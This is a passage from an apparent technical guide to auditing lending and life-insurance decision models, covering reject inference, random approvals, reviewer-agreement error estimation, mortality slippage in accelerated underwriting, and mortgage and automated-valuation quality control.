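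*Fighting Sampling Bias* compared several methods on small loans that the fintech company Monedo made in Spain. The comparison is unusually informative because Monedo had also approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally have refused. The table shows the share of loans that would have gone bad under each method if the lender had accepted the safest 20% to 40% of applicants. A loan counts as bad if the borrower missed payments for at least three consecutive months.

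| Method | What has to be true for it to work | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore refused applicants | Patterns among accepted applicants also hold for refused ones | 23.9% |
| Label all refused applicants as bad | Almost none would have repaid | 31.4% |
| Label them with the existing model and a fixed threshold | The model is reliable for people it refused | 24.6% |
| Parceling | The analyst chose the right default rate for each band | 24.0% |
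| Give more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the whole population | Approval depended only on recorded data | 23.5% |
| Heckman model, which estimates approval and repayment together | The unrecorded influences on both follow an assumed pattern | 23.8% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | The labels it is most confident about are mostly right | 22.1% |

The last method, proposed in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, discards the refused applicants who are most and least like accepted ones, labels only those for whom a simple model makes confident predictions, and trains a stronger model on the enlarged data. It repeats the labeling until the stronger model stops improving. This lowered the share of bad loans by 1.8 percentage points compared with ignoring refused applicants. The other methods lowered it by less than half a point or raised it, so a lender that picks a standard method may gain nothing.

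Refused applicants matter more in evaluating a model than in training one, and evaluation is the auditor's main concern. In a simulation, testing a model only on accepted applicants suggested that 1.4% of its future loans would go bad, but the actual figure was 21%. *Fighting Sampling Bias* proposes assigning each refused applicant a random outcome based on an old score, calculating the model's performance, and averaging the results over many draws. On Monedo's data, this cut the typical error in the predicted share of bad loans from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3.

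Monedo approved loans automatically, so it probably had few overrides based on private information. In the simulation, the averaged estimates became less accurate as overrides increased, though they were still more accurate than testing on accepted applicants alone. For training, the Heckman model did better than self-learning once overrides exceeded 20% of applications. A lender whose staff often overrule the model may therefore not get Monedo's results.

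### Repayment at other lenders

Some refused applicants borrow elsewhere, and a credit bureau may have a record of how they repaid. These records are better than a guess, but the other lender also chose whom to approve. If 300 of 1,000 refused applicants get a similar loan elsewhere and 36 default, their default rate is 12%. The other 700 could have any default rate, so the records show only that the rate for all 1,000 is between 3.6% and 73.6%. The 12% rate would apply to everyone only if the other lender's choices were unrelated to risk, which is unlikely because lenders try to approve people who will repay.

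The loans must also be similar. Someone who would have defaulted on a $10,000 loan at 30% interest might have repaid $5,000 at 12%. The method is most useful for people who narrowly miss one lender's cut-off but whom many competitors accept, and least useful for a farmer or seasonal worker whom every lender refuses.

A bureau score is a weaker substitute for a repayment record because it is another model's prediction. On Monedo's data, labeling refused applicants by their bureau scores led to a bad-loan rate of 25.1%, higher than when those applicants were left out.

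### Approving some refused applicants at random

Random approval needs the weakest assumptions, because chance decides which refused applicants get a loan. At Monedo, 66% of the randomly approved loans went bad, compared with 39% of those approved normally. Monedo had historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. These figures imply that very roughly 73% to 84% of the loans it refused would have gone bad. The lender was right to refuse most of these applicants, but perhaps one in five would have repaid.

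If the lender in the earlier example approved 400 of its low-income applicants at random, it could estimate their 21% default rate to within about four percentage points, but it would expect to lose $264,000. Borrowers who defaulted would suffer too, so a lender might reasonably exclude people for whom the loan would clearly be ruinous, or make the test loans smaller. But smaller loans are easier to repay, so they may make the refused applicants look safer than they are.

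A lender can reduce the cost by varying the odds of random approval with the applicant's risk. It might approve at random one in ten applicants who are just beyond the cut-off and one in 100 of the riskiest, then count each loan 10 or 100 times respectively. But weighting can't recover the outcomes of applicants who had no chance of approval. Reviewers must also be unable to veto the random approvals, or the approved group would again depend on what they noticed.

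The lender can also use the draw to compare the reviewer with the model, by asking the reviewer for a decision on every refused file before drawing the 400. In the example, the 400 would include about 80 parents whom the reviewer wanted to approve and 320 people whom the reviewer also wanted to refuse. The lender would expect four defaults in the first group and 80 in the second, and could see that the reviewer was right about both.

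### Comparing strict and lenient reviewers

A lender that assigns files at random among many reviewers may already have something close to random approvals. An applicant refused by a strict reviewer could have been assigned to a lenient one and received the loan. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses this idea in a method called *contraction*.

Suppose two reviewers each get 1,000 randomly assigned applications. The lenient one approves 800, of whom 80 default, and the strict one approves 600, of whom 48 default. The lender takes the following steps to see how the model would do at the strict reviewer's approval rate.

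1. It takes the 800 loans that the lenient reviewer approved, all of which have known outcomes.
2. It ranks them by the model's estimate of risk and removes the riskiest 200.
3. It counts the defaults among the remaining 600 and compares them with the strict reviewer's 48.

If 36 of the 600 defaulted, the model seems to have chosen better than the strict reviewer. The difference of 12 could be luck, though, so a reliable comparison would need several times as many files.

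The comparison also favors the model because the lenient reviewer had already refused 200 applicants, perhaps based on information unavailable to any model. If the model alone would have approved 30 of them, and 12 of those would have defaulted, its total could rise to about 45 defaults, almost as many as the strict reviewer's. Contraction therefore works best when the most lenient reviewer refuses very few people, or mainly those whom the model would also refuse. It can't show how the model would perform at an approval rate above 80%. Mathioudakis notes in *A Causal Approach for Selective Labels* that it also needs reviewers at each level of leniency that the lender wants to compare.

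Lakkaraju and colleagues tested contraction on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. The method suits bail decisions because courts often assign judges more or less by chance. Many lenders, however, send farm loans to a farm specialist and large loans to senior staff. A specialist who approves more farmers may be getting farmers who are better credit risks, which would make the comparison meaningless. In a traffic-light system, contraction would also cover only the yellow cases, because reviewers never see the others.

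*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) works out what conclusions such data can support. In the example, the lenient reviewer made 200 more loans and had 32 more defaults. If the lenient reviewer would have approved everyone the strict one approved, the extra borrowers had a default rate of 32/200, or 16%. Extending this rate to all applicants requires also assuming that, among people with the same recorded data, the gap in the reviewers' approval rates is unrelated to the chance of default. Good reviewers will usually violate this assumption, because they are most likely to agree about the very safe and the very risky applicants.

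Chen and colleagues consider this kind of assumption too strong and also derive ranges that don't need it. In the example, between 80 and 280 of the lenient reviewer's 1,000 applicants would default, depending on how many of the 200 refused applicants would. The overall default rate is therefore between 8% and 28%, apart from sampling error. This range is too wide for setting a price, but it would be enough to reject a model that put the average risk at 5%.

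Another approach is to fill in missing outcomes when reviewers agree. If every reviewer refuses a certain kind of applicant, the lender assumes that those applicants would have defaulted. Chen and colleagues describe earlier research that does this. The assumption is reasonable if the reviewers are experts who reach the same view independently, but if they all learned the same old rule about seasonal workers, it adds their prejudice to the training data.

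Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues instead randomize whether the human decision maker sees the AI recommendation. Since the recommendation can affect the outcome only by changing the person's decision, the design lets researchers compare the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. A lender could run such a test without deliberately approving anyone its staff would refuse.

### Second looks at refused applications

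Many mortgage lenders already re-examine refused applications, although usually to find lost business or prevent discrimination rather than to measure errors. LaCour-Little of Wells Fargo told the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that a second review typically covers applications whose credit score was too low. Reviewers look for compensating factors that the score leaves out and decide whether these outweigh the low score. Fifth Third's weekly review committee included the manager of the mortgage business and staff from compliance and community affairs.

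Kevin Stein of the California Reinvestment Committee, a coalition of community groups, wanted a few senior people to hold this authority, because more reviewers mean more chances to treat similar applicants differently. He suggested they consider rent and utility payments for people with little credit history and record the reason for every exception. He also thought existing programs could be "more theoretical than real", merely confirming the first refusal. A lender learns little about its model from a program that almost never changes a decision, since the reviewers may be right to agree or may not be checking.

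Reviewers may change a decision but generally not the standard used to make it. The *Fair Lending* (2023) handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, reprints a 1994 policy statement on this point. A bank may limit its review to proposed refusals of applicants from a protected group, such as a racial minority, if the purpose is to make sure it applies its standards uniformly. It may compare those files with approved files from similarly qualified people outside the group. With some legal exceptions, it may not use a looser standard for that group. It may also review all refusals, a sample of them, or those in a certain income range.

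The main objection is that a committee that sees only refusals can create unequal treatment while trying to prevent it. Suppose it approves a Black applicant who had two late payments because of a past illness, but nobody reviewed last month's refusal of a white applicant with the same history. The committee may instead be more willing to make exceptions for white applicants. Dan Immergluck, a researcher who contributed to the San Francisco Fed's collection, cited Deposit Guaranty, a lender found to have favored non-minority applicants in its overrides.

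A column in American Banker argues that many committees focus on finding a way to make the loan in front of them and give too little attention to how they treated other applicants. It proposes comparing each file with similar files from approved and refused applicants, both minority and non-minority. For a $250,000 mortgage, the bank might pull every file with an income of $50,000 to $70,000, one or two late mortgage payments and no recent bankruptcy. The column calls this easy and cheap, which is plausible for ordinary applications, but there may be no similar file for the unusual ones that most need human judgment.

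Reviewing approved files also makes the audit more informative. Suppose a committee overturns 40 of 400 refusals, and also reviews 400 approved files of similar risk without seeing the decisions. If it would refuse 40 of those, the model and the committee may simply judge close cases differently. If it would refuse only five, the evidence that the model is too strict is much stronger. Neither result shows who would have repaid, and even a consistent committee can be wrong about that.

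### Estimating how many errors two reviewers missed

Comparing the committee's decisions with the model's assumes that the committee is right. When nobody can supply a reference decision for every file, an auditor can still learn something from how often two imperfect reviewers agree. The simplest method, *capture-recapture*, comes from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches and marks some, puts them back and later catches a second batch. If the second batch includes half the marked fish, it probably contains about half of all the fish.

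Suppose reviewers A and B separately read the same 1,000 files. A finds 60 errors, B finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. B found half of A's errors, so B probably finds about half of all errors, which makes the total

60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together they found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different errors, leaving an estimated 20 that neither found. Sampling error alone gives the estimated total of 100 a range of roughly 85 to 115.

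The estimate depends on two conditions. Every item on the lists must be a real error, and A must be no more likely to find the errors that B finds than the ones B misses. If A finds a share a of the N errors, B finds a share b, and both find a share c, the formula gives

Na × Nb / Nc = N × ab/c

When the reviewers work independently, c equals ab and the estimate is N. When they tend to find the same errors, c is larger than ab and the estimate is too low.

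Suppose forged payslips cause 50 more errors, which neither reviewer could detect from the file. The lists still contain 60, 50 and 30 errors, so the formula still gives 100. But the true total is now 150, and the reviewers missed 70 errors instead of 20. The same three counts are compatible with many totals, depending on how A's and B's findings are correlated.

| Correlation between the reviewers' finds | Total errors | Errors both missed |
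|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.17 | 120 | 40 |
| 0.29 | 150 | 70 |
| 0.38 | 200 | 120 |
| 0.45 | 300 | 220 |

If the reviewers specialize in different things, the estimate will instead be too high. For example, if A mostly checks income and B mostly checks property values, few errors will be on both lists. But two people with the same training and the same file will probably notice the same obvious errors, so an auditor should usually treat the estimate as a minimum. A third reviewer would reveal some of the correlation between pairs, but the estimate would still leave out the forged payslips, because none of the three would find them.

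### When reviewers also raise false alarms

Reviewers sometimes mark a sound decision as an error, and capture-recapture cannot account for this. Two reviewers seldom raise the same false alarm, so false alarms lengthen both lists but add little to the overlap, which inflates the estimate. If ten items on each of the two lists above were false alarms, none of them shared, the lists would contain 50 and 40 real errors, with 30 on both, and the estimated total would be 67 instead of 100.

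*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed how to estimate false alarms as well, for two medical tests when no perfect test for the disease exists. Applied to an audit, the model requires the two reviewers to judge files from two groups with different shares of errors. Each reviewer must be equally accurate in both groups, and the reviewers' mistakes must be independent of each other, both among files that contain errors and among files that don't.

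Consider 1,000 applications that came through brokers and 1,000 that came through the lender's branches.

| | Broker files | Branch files |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers mark an error | 227 | 116 |
| Only A does | 123 | 84 |
| Only B does | 113 | 104 |
| Neither does | 537 | 696 |

The six unknowns are the share of errors in each group, the share of errors each reviewer catches, and the share of sound files each reviewer wrongly marks. Each column provides three independent numbers, because the fourth follows from the total of 1,000, so the two columns give just enough numbers to solve for the unknowns. The solution is that 40% of broker files and 20% of branch files contain errors. A catches 80% of errors and wrongly marks 5% of sound files, while B catches 70% and wrongly marks 10%. Capture-recapture would have given about 524 and 379 errors instead of 400 and 200.

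A second solution swaps "error" and "sound", which would mean both reviewers are usually wrong. The auditor rules it out by assuming the reviewers do better than chance. The two groups must also have clearly different error rates, because otherwise the second column only repeats the information in the first.

If R reviewers judge files from G groups, there are 2R + G unknowns and G(2ᴿ − 1) independent numbers. Allowing correlated mistakes between reviewers adds two unknowns per pair, one for files with errors and one for sound files.

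| Reviewers | Groups | Independent numbers | Unknowns if mistakes are independent | Unknowns if pairs can be correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 9 | 21 |

With two reviewers and two groups, the auditor can't estimate the correlation between the reviewers or test whether it is zero. A third group provides enough numbers to estimate it, but only if the reviewers' accuracy and their correlation are the same in all three groups. Even then, the estimate may be imprecise or not unique.

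When conditional independence fails, the results can still look normal. Suppose 100 of the 600 broker files that the model counts as sound contain forged payslips, and both reviewers treat them exactly like sound files. The counts in the table don't change, so the model's estimates are still 400 errors, with A catching 80% of them, when there are really 500 and A catches 65%. The estimates are wrong because the model treats the reviewers' agreement as accuracy, even when they make the same mistake.

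### Combining many judges

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a more general model for several judges and any number of possible answers. It suits life insurance, where underwriters choose among risk classes. For each judge, the model estimates a table showing how often the judge gives each answer for each possible right answer. An underwriter who often puts class 2 applicants in class 3 but never in class 4 would have a different table from one who makes the opposite mistake.

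With J judges and K classes, the tables contain JK(K − 1) unknowns, and the class frequencies add K − 1 more. If every judge sees every case, the data provide Kᴶ − 1 independent numbers. Three underwriters and four classes give 39 unknowns and 63 numbers. Two underwriters give 27 unknowns and only 15 numbers, so two opinions per case are not enough to determine all the unknowns.

The calculation starts with a rough answer for each case, such as the majority vote. It uses those answers to estimate each judge's table, then uses the tables to recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to judges who seem reliable. It repeats both steps until the results stop changing. This works better than a majority vote when some judges are much more accurate than others, provided their mistakes are independent.

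A lender that includes several similar models can get a badly wrong answer. Suppose 60% of applicants deserve a loan, two models are each right 90% of the time, and an underwriter is right 95% of the time. Both models approve an applicant and the underwriter refuses. If the three judges err independently, the odds that the applicant deserves the loan are

(0.6/0.4) × (0.9/0.1) × (0.9/0.1) × (0.05/0.95) ≈ 6.4

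which is a probability of 86%. If the second model merely copies the first, its vote adds nothing and one factor of nine disappears. The probability is then 42%, and the underwriter is more likely to be right.

This problem gets worse as the calculation repeats. Each time the two models outvote the underwriter, the method counts a mistake against her and gives her less weight in the next round. It may end up rating the models as nearly perfect and the underwriter as poor, although she was the most accurate of the three. Adding more copies increases the distortion. Kohli's nine language models, which together provided about as much information as two independent judges, would make the method far too confident.

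The auditor can reduce the problem with a few reference decisions. In the capture-recapture example, neither reviewer marked 920 of the 1,000 files. The auditor could have an assessor fully assess a random 300 of these. The assessor should find about seven errors if the reviewers missed 20, or about 23 if they missed 70, including the 50 forged payslips, provided the assessor has the employers' payroll records.

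## Random re-underwriting in life insurance and mortgage lending

Many life insurers already obtain reference decisions for a random sample of cases to check accelerated underwriting, in which applicants who look healthy on paper skip the medical tests. According to PartnerRe's *Surprise Findings* (2026), credible direct measurements of mortality under these programs are many years away. PartnerRe is a reinsurer, a company that takes on part of other insurers' risk.

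Insurers use two kinds of random audit. In a random holdout, some applicants who qualified to skip the tests go through full underwriting anyway, before the insurer issues a policy. In a post-issue audit, an underwriter reads the customer's medical records after the insurer has issued the policy and estimates which risk class full underwriting would have given. The post-issue audit therefore only approximates the reference decision that a holdout produces.

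Munich Re's *Random holdouts*, a paper from the reinsurer's Canadian business, recommends drawing the holdouts after all the automated rules have run, from the cases the system would have accepted. An earlier draw would include people whom a later rule would have sent for tests anyway. Munich Re also stresses that holdouts are for measuring a program, not for protecting the insurer. If an insurer holds out 5% of these applicants, the other 95% get their policies without tests, including nearly all those it should have refused.

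### From risk classes to mortality slippage

To analyze an audit, the insurer counts cases by the class the accelerated process assigned and the class the audit found. The table shows invented results for 1,000 holdouts. The percentages are each class's relative mortality, where 100% is the average for people accepted at standard rates or better. They follow an example in *Accelerated Underwriting in Focus*, a study by Swiss Re, another reinsurer.

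| Assigned class | Audit: super preferred (75%) | Audit: preferred (90%) | Audit: standard (120%) | Audit: tobacco user (275%) | Audit: refuse (500%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super preferred (75%) | 330 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 400 |
| Preferred (90%) | 20 | 235 | 35 | 5 | 5 | 300 |
| Standard (120%) | 0 | 20 | 265 | 10 | 5 | 300 |
| Total | 350 | 295 | 320 | 20 | 15 | 1,000 |

The two decisions agree in 830 cases, or 83%. Mortality slippage is the extra mortality that the insurer should expect because of the other 170. Holt (2023), in *Confusing the Matrix Part II*, describes the usual calculation, which divides the total relative mortality of the audited classes by that of the assigned classes:

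(350 × 75 + 295 × 90 + 320 × 120 + 20 × 275 + 15 × 500) / (400 × 75 + 300 × 90 + 300 × 120) = 104,200 / 93,000 ≈ 1.12

The slippage is therefore about 12%. The 15 people whom the insurer should have refused account for 6.5 percentage points of it, and the 20 undisclosed tobacco users for 3.7. The 95 people who got a slightly too favorable class add only 2.7 points. Another 40 got a class that was too expensive, which reduces the slippage by one point.

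The result depends heavily on the 500% assumed for people the insurer should have refused. At 300%, the slippage would be 8.8%. Insurers have little data on how long such people live because they have always turned them away. To address this, PartnerRe matched laboratory results from millions of applicants with death records. Its earlier research had put the average at 550%, and the new results for individual tests were above that figure in some cases and below it in others.

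The timing of the extra deaths also varied. Relative mortality among people with severely abnormal results on a liver test was very high in the first years and then fell steeply, but it stayed more constant among people with a body mass index above 50. A single percentage does not show this difference, which matters to an insurer selling ten-year policies.

### Why more agreement can go with more slippage

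Munich Re has collected random audits of more than 33,000 people from 30 US programs, with data through the end of 2023. *Accelerated Underwriting* (Seeman and Herzog, 2024) reports that 81% of the audited cases kept the same class. It estimates mortality slippage at 12% from holdouts and 15% from post-issue audits. But Munich Re's *Misclassification reasons driving mortality slippage in accelerated underwriting* reports that post-issue audits agreed with the accelerated decision more often, in 86% of cases compared with 77% for holdouts.

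Both results can hold at once because the agreement rate counts every difference equally, however large. The next table illustrates this with invented counts that match Munich Re's two agreement rates. The average assigned class has a relative mortality of 93%, as in the earlier example.

| Audit finding | Change in relative mortality per case | Per 1,000 holdouts | Per 1,000 post-issue audits |
|---|---|---|---|
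| Same class | 0 | 770 | 860 |
| Better class | −20 points | 45 | 5 |
| Slightly worse class | +25 points | 153 | 99 |
| Undisclosed tobacco use | +175 points | 21 | 14 |
| Should have been refused | +400 points | 11 | 22 |
| **Mortality slippage** | | **12%** | **15%** |

The holdouts find 90 more disagreements than the post-issue audits, but most are small. The audits find 11 more people whom the insurer should have refused, and these cases matter more than all the other disagreements.

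The two audits find different things partly because they use different evidence. Insurance laboratories routinely test for cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, whereas doctors may not know about or record a patient's smoking. Of the confirmed tobacco users in Munich Re's data, 40% had not disclosed their tobacco use, and the nondisclosure rate was 1.5 times as high in holdouts as in post-issue audits. Holdouts also found cholesterol problems twice as often. Medical records more often revealed undisclosed illnesses and substance use, and in those cases the auditor usually concluded that the insurer should have refused or postponed the application.

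A holdout can miss a serious error even though it uses full underwriting. If an applicant hides a history of drug abuse and then passes the blood test, both the accelerated decision and the reference decision will be wrong. A post-issue audit might find the drug history but fail to detect that an applicant smokes. Seeman and Herzog recommend using both methods because each catches some errors that the other misses.

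"Reverse misclassifications", where the accelerated process assigns too expensive a class, were nine times as common in holdouts as in post-issue audits. Post-issue auditors mostly look for reasons to make a decision less favorable, and they review only people who bought the policy. Someone offered too high a price may buy from a competitor instead. The insurer then doesn't collect the extra premium that would offset other mistakes, so Swiss Re gave reverse misclassifications less weight in its own estimates. Removing them from the first example would raise the slippage from 12% to 13%.

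Withdrawals can hide many more applicants whom the insurer should refuse. An applicant who lied about smoking can withdraw after learning that the insurer wants a urine sample. Munich Re's 2022 survey found an average withdrawal rate of 10% among holdouts, and Swiss Re has seen rates from 10% to well over 30%. Suppose an insurer draws 1,000 holdouts, 100 withdraw, and it should refuse nine of the 900 who stay and ten of the 100 who leave. The audit would show that 1.0% should be refused, but the true share of those drawn is 1.9%. Replacing the people who withdraw with new random draws will repeat the bias. Reading their medical records would help, if they had already given permission.

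Seeman and Herzog also mention a "sentinel effect", in which applicants answer more truthfully if they know they might be tested. They list it among the likely reasons holdouts give lower slippage estimates than post-issue audits. More truthful answers would reduce errors, but they wouldn't make a holdout better at finding the errors that remain.

### How far to trust the figures

Only four of Munich Re's 30 programs supplied both kinds of audit, so differences between programs could explain some of the gap between 12% and 15%, although Seeman and Herzog saw the same pattern within programs. *2022 Accelerated Underwriting Practices Survey Report* (Klein and Li, 2023), a survey by the consulting firm Milliman for the Society of Actuaries, found the opposite order. Estimates from holdouts averaged 17% across 15 insurers, and estimates from post-issue audits averaged 9% across six insurers.

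The survey gave every insurer equal weight, and one holdout estimate was 70%, while the other 14 averaged about 13%. The survey is more independent of the reinsurers, but it has few respondents and relies on their own estimates. Munich Re's larger collection of individual audits is probably better evidence about the order, though neither source shows that that order would hold for a particular insurer.

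Swiss Re studied more than 37,000 audited policies from over 25 insurers and found average slippage of about 15%. Many programs have slippage between 7% and 13%, but many others are between 20% and 30%, and some are higher. Of every 100 audited policies, 1.8 went to people the insurer should have refused or postponed, and these caused 40% of the slippage. Another 2.1 went to tobacco users at nontobacco prices and caused about 20%.

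The agreement between Munich Re and Swiss Re is somewhat reassuring, but their studies are not independent measurements of mortality. Some insurers may have given data to both reinsurers, and both use full underwriting or medical records as the standard. Both also sell services to the insurers whose programs they assess. Their figures may still be correct.

Both reinsurers found that slippage has tended to rise. Swiss Re attributes this partly to insurers waiving tests for a larger share of applicants. Programs that accelerated more than half of eligible applicants had about twice the slippage of programs that accelerated fewer than 40%. Customers and agents have also learned which applications avoid a blood test, and this attracts people with something to hide. Yet 21% of the companies that answered Gen Re's 2025 question about pricing didn't include slippage in their prices.

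### Small samples and rare mistakes

An insurer that wants to set prices from its own audit needs to know how much the audit's result could vary by chance. *Confusing the Matrix* (Holt and Shubert, 2024), a Society of Actuaries newsletter article by two actuaries at the reinsurer RGA, estimates this variation using the bootstrap method.

1. Draw a case at random from the audit, record it and put it back.
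2. Repeat until the new sample is as large as the original, then calculate its slippage.
3. Do this 100,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 90% of the results.

In an example with made-up data, the slippage was 10.9%. Suppose the insurer had assumed 8% when it set its prices. With 300 audited cases, 8% was within the method's range, so the insurer had no clear reason to change its prices. With 3,000 cases in the same proportions, 8% was outside the range, and the insurer could conclude that its assumption was too low.

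In this section's first example, with 1,000 holdouts, the 90% range around the 12% estimate is roughly 9% to 15%. It would be about 6% to 18% with 300 holdouts and 10% to 14% with 3,000. Munich Re suggests several hundred to 1,000 holdouts a year, which is enough to detect a badly performing program but not to distinguish 11% from 13%.

Most of this uncertainty comes from a few cases. In Holt and Shubert's sample of 300, three people whom the insurer should have refused accounted for 3.4 of the 10.9 points. Finding one more or one fewer would have changed the estimate by more than a point. PartnerRe's *The Volatility Effect of Declinable Labs in Small Sample Sizes* describes a simulation of 1,000 policies for 50-year-old men, in a program that caught a typical share of dangerous laboratory results. The median run had 9 missed refusals, with 5 at the 10th percentile and 13 at the 90th. In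 the first example, the difference between 5 and 13 would equal about 3.5 points of slippage.

The bootstrap can't correct for a mistake that isn't in the sample. If one applicant in 200 should have been refused, a sample of 300 will include no such applicants about 22% of the time. Every bootstrap sample drawn from it will also include none, and the range will be misleadingly narrow. Holt and Shubert mention adding a small number of cases to the empty cells, or borrowing the expected number from industry studies. Borrowing seems better, since an arbitrary number could determine most of the answer.

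Combining many years of audits makes the sample larger but can hide a recent change. If slippage was 10% for three years and 18% in the fourth, with equal samples each year, the combined figure is only 12%. Holt and Shubert recommend starting a new count after a major change, such as a new model or a new group of agents. The insurer's estimate will be less certain for a while, but even an accurate average of the old program would be of little use for pricing the new one.

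### Turning findings into new inputs

Audits are more useful if the insurer records why each decision differed. Pickett and Kachelmuss, in *Accelerated Underwriting Analysis*, suggest asking, for each misclassified case, which additional data source would have revealed the problem. Of the three sources they compare, electronic health records give the fullest picture but are available for only 30% to 40% of applicants. Past results from clinical laboratories are available for 60% to 70%, and insurance claims from doctors and hospitals for more than 80% with some vendors.

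Munich Re tested health records as an underwriting input because its post-issue audits kept finding undisclosed illnesses. Underwriters assessed more than 800 files from several insurers using different amounts of evidence, and Munich Re recorded how their assessments changed when they also saw the health records. In accelerated underwriting, the share of cases they could decide without traditional tests rose from 68% to 79%. The additional decisions included both offers and refusals.

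The health records also changed some of the accelerated process's decisions, turning offers into refusals (4%) or referrals to an underwriter (8%). An audit had found that this input was missing, and a second study tested adding it. Munich Re concluded that adding the records might bring mortality back to the level expected under full underwriting.

The benefit is limited to applicants whose records the insurer can find. If slippage was 12% and evenly spread, finding records for 35% of applicants and eliminating all slippage among them would lower the overall rate only to 7.8%. The reduction could be smaller, because people who avoid doctors have fewer records and may have more undiagnosed illness. Swiss Re suggests this is one reason why slippage in its study was higher for men (16.7%) than for women (10.3%).

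RGA ran a similar test on past applications to two insurers. *Assessing Mortality Impact of Digital Underwriting Evidence* (Hu, Pickett and Waas, 2025) compares full underwriting with decisions based on eight combinations of evidence. All three new sources reduced slippage, health records most of all, and the three together reduced it more than any one alone. Underwriters tended to ask for more information when they saw medical claims, so a source can improve accuracy but slow the process.

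Better inputs also create a problem for the audit, because the new process may correctly refuse someone whom full underwriting would accept. *Hidden Assumptions Behind Insurance Mortality Slippage Estimates* (Hu and Pickett, 2026) describes two ways to treat these cases. Suppose both processes accept the same 900 people. The new process also accepts 20 people whom full underwriting would refuse, and refuses 30 whom full underwriting would accept. Assume that average relative mortality is 100% for people whom full underwriting accepts and 500% for those it refuses.

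- If the 30 are ordinary applicants whom the new process refused for no good reason, the 920 people it accepts have an average relative mortality of 108.7%. Slippage is 8.7%.
- If the 30 are as unhealthy as the people whom full underwriting refuses, the shared 900 must be healthier than average, at 86.7%. The 920 then average 95.7%, so the new process *lowers* mortality by 4.3%.

The same table of decisions can therefore make the new process look worse or better than full underwriting. Under the second assumption, full underwriting is no longer the reference decision, because the new process uses information that full underwriting lacks. Hu and colleagues calculated slippage both ways in the two-insurer test and reported the results as a range. An insurer could narrow the range by having a doctor review some of the 30 refusals, using both the health records and the laboratory results.

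### Percentages and dollars

Hu and Kocisak (2026), in *Measuring Mortality Slippage in Accelerated Underwriting*, recommend that insurers measure slippage in money as well as a percentage, because the percentage doesn't show how much they will lose. The measure is the present value of the extra death benefits they expect to pay because of each misclassification. In one example, a 35-year-old man who doesn't use tobacco buys $250,000 of cover for 20 years. The accelerated process puts him in the super preferred class, but full underwriting would have put him in standard, and the expected cost to the insurer is $69.

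Insuring someone who should have been refused can cost far more. In PartnerRe's simulation, the policies averaged $1 million over ten years, and the median cost of missed refusals was $261,750. The median number of missed refusals was nine, so each cost about $29,000, more than 400 times the cost of misclassifying the 35-year-old. Averaged over all 1,000 policies, the cost was about $262 per policy.

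Hu and Kocisak think the measure should depend on the program's purpose. If the insurer waives tests only to save money, it should compare the savings with the extra claims in dollars. If waiving tests saves $150 per applicant, a program like the one PartnerRe simulated would lose $112 per policy, but a program for younger people with smaller policies might well make a profit.

If the purpose is to increase sales, Hu and Kocisak prefer the percentage, and compare slippage to the cost of a sales promotion. This argument is less convincing, because slippage also affects policies that the insurer would have sold anyway. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with expected claims of $3,000 and a profit of $500. Slippage of 10% adds $300 in claims per policy and reduces the profit on each to $200. Ignoring savings on tests, the insurer would have to sell 2,500 policies to make the same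 total profit. The percentage is useful for comparing programs, but the insurer needs the dollar amount to decide whether its own program is worthwhile.

The cost also depends on how long customers keep their policies. Customers charged too little have a good reason to stay, since another insurer might discover the illness. Holt modeled customers as keeping or dropping policies according to the class they were *given*. The extra mortality then grew for some years before declining, because the most badly misclassified people stayed longer than others with the same health. A first-year estimate would miss this increase.

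### Closed mortgages

Mortgage lenders also audit random samples, including the monthly sample of closed loans that Fannie Mae requires. The reviewer asks the employer to confirm the borrower's job and income, orders a new credit report and gets a second opinion on the property's value. The review uses these outside sources because a reviewer who only reread the file would trust the same forged payslip as the original underwriter. Checking with the employer exposes a false income much as a cotinine test exposes a smoker.

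A discrepancy counts as an error only if it would have changed the decision. Suppose a borrower reported a monthly income of $8,000 and has monthly debt payments of $3,200, or 40% of income, and the lender's limit is 45%. If the employer reports $7,500, the ratio is 43% and the lender would still have made the loan, but at $6,400 the ratio is 50% and the approval was an error. The reviewer must also establish what was true on the day of the decision, because a new credit report may show a car loan the borrower took out later.

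Lenders summarize these reviews as a defect rate, the share of reviewed loans with a defect. This rate has the same weakness as the agreement rate in life insurance if it counts a missing signature and an invented job equally, so a lender should report serious defects separately. It also shouldn't read much into a single month's rate. Suppose a lender closes 500 loans a month, reviews 50, and 2% of all its loans have serious defects. It will find no serious defects in about 36% of months, and three or more, an apparent rate of at least 6%, in about 8% of months. A year of 600 reviews should find about 12, which would put the true rate between 1% and 3.5%.

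### Automated home valuations

Since October 1, 2025, a US rule has also required random tests of automated valuation models, which estimate what a home is worth. A lender that relies on too high an estimate may lend more than it could recover by selling the home. Mayer Brown's *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025) explains that the rule applies when mortgage originators and secondary market issuers (firms that package mortgages into securities) use these models to value a borrower's main home. Six federal agencies adopted the rule in August 2024, according to FHFA's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024).

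According to the official summary in the Federal Register, a firm's quality controls should give good reason to trust the estimates, guard against manipulated data, test random samples of valuations, follow nondiscrimination laws and try to prevent conflicts of interest. The rule sets no sample size or maximum error, so two lenders could run very different tests and both comply.

A lender could compare a random sample of the model's estimates of home values with sale prices or independent appraisals. Sale prices are available for only some loans, because a homeowner who refinances doesn't sell the home. Appraisals can cover every case in the sample, but they are also estimates. The lender should check how far the model's estimate is from the appraisal and whether the difference would have changed the loan.

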